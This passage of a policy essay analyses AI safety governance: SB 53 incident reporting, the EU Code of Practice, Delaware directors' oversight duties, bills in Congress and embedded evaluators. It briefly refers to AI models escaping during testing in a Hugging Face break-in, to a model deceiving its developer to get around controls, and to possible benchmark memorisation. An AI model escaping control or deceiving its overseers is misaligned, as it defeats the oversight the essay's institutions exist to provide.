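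A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify is debatable. Most of the law's definitions require death, injury or a catastrophe, so the break-in would probably qualify only if it counted as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

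SB 53 also addresses part of Jones's complaint. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell officers and directors about the reports at least every quarter. However, these protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and the dangers they report must be catastrophic. Jones was doing his own research into violent and sexualised images, so he probably would not have met either condition. The three OpenAI researchers' jobs fit the law much better.

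SB 53 faced its first public test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and no public ruling appears to have followed. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

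A law like this gives companies a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did so in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply. According to the group, the framework leaves out several commitments in the older Preparedness Framework, including the SAG's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The criticism needs some qualification, because much smaller disasters count as severe under the newer framework. But if the group is right, OpenAI could stop using the SAG for these judgments without violating the newer framework.

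Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking severe risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A directors' committee with no staff would fit poorly with that commitment. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

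Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the European market, which includes how they use the model to develop or evaluate other models. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this list more easily than it fits California's, although a company might argue that the rules don't cover a model it hasn't released. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

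### The directors' own duty

Delaware law can make directors personally liable for a failure of oversight. This law covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not Microsoft, which is incorporated in Washington State. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors of Delaware companies have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, and then to act on its warnings.

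In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The directors had no process of their own for monitoring food safety. Two years later, a lower court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft.

Model safety is arguably as central to an AI developer as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. A review body that reports regularly to directors is the kind of system these courts looked for, so directors have a selfish reason to want one. Regular reports also put warnings on record, which makes them harder to ignore.

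The duty is easy to satisfy, though. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that directors made no real attempt at oversight or knowingly disregarded a danger. Directors who met, read the file and made a terrible decision would almost certainly be safe from liability. So would directors whom an executive had misled, unless they had good reason to doubt the executive and did nothing. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers have a duty of oversight too, so an executive who hid a serious warning could also face a claim.

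A nonprofit has no shareholders to bring such a case. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a charity's beneficiaries, and for OpenAI the Delaware Department of Justice takes these to be "all of humanity". This is a difficult job for one elected official, given the size of OpenAI's legal budget.

### Compulsory testing and the bills in Congress

By late 2026 some companies were asking for tougher rules. In August OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53, saying it wanted to raise standards across the industry, according to Fortune (2026). In December Microsoft went further in *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), which proposes compulsory government testing of models at "the true frontier" before release. Companies would still do their own evaluations, and qualified outsiders would also assess the models.

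Microsoft also wants legislation that lets governments respond in steps, from demanding information or more safeguards to restricting access to computing power. The request is striking because Microsoft sells computing power. But it may burden Microsoft less than its rivals if OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are more advanced than its own.

Three major AI proposals were before Congress in early December, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and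 make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

### Whether outside approval could replace internal review

Government approval would probably depend heavily on the company's own evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, decides whether to approve a medicine, but the manufacturer usually runs the trials. An AI regulator would similarly need the developer to explain how it trained the model, what went wrong in testing and which safeguards will be active at launch.

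Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers. Without knowing about that suspicion, a government tester could not have told whether the score reflected hacking skill or memorized answers.

A regulator risks checking only the company's paperwork. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, and the agency's officials did not fully understand the flight-control software involved. To avoid this, government testers need their own access to the AI model and enough time to run experiments that the company didn't suggest. They can also bring expertise and sensitive data that the company lacks. Microsoft points to both, and they could matter a great deal in judging whether a model would help somebody build a weapon.

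Approval before release would also have come too late for Hugging Face, since the models escaped during testing. Evaluators who work inside the company have a better chance of noticing an escape like that. OpenAI has begun a voluntary version of this arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, so its inclusion is encouraging. But unlike a government evaluator, these assessors are there at OpenAI's invitation.

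Most products would never reach a government tester, because Microsoft's proposal concerns a handful of frontier models and the company reviews thousands of products and features a year. The companion chatbot runs on a six-month-old model and would probably not interest a frontier regulator. If its reviewers don't insist on the volunteer trial, anybody else probably won't either.

A government and a company's own reviewers may also disagree about a model. The safest approach would be to treat government approval as a minimum, so that either could still block the release. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General seems to allow for this, because it lets the SSC halt a release and makes no exception for models a regulator has cleared. But the committee might find this power hard to use against a model the government had just approved, because it would need evidence the government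 had missed or misjudged, and both would have reviewed largely the same material.
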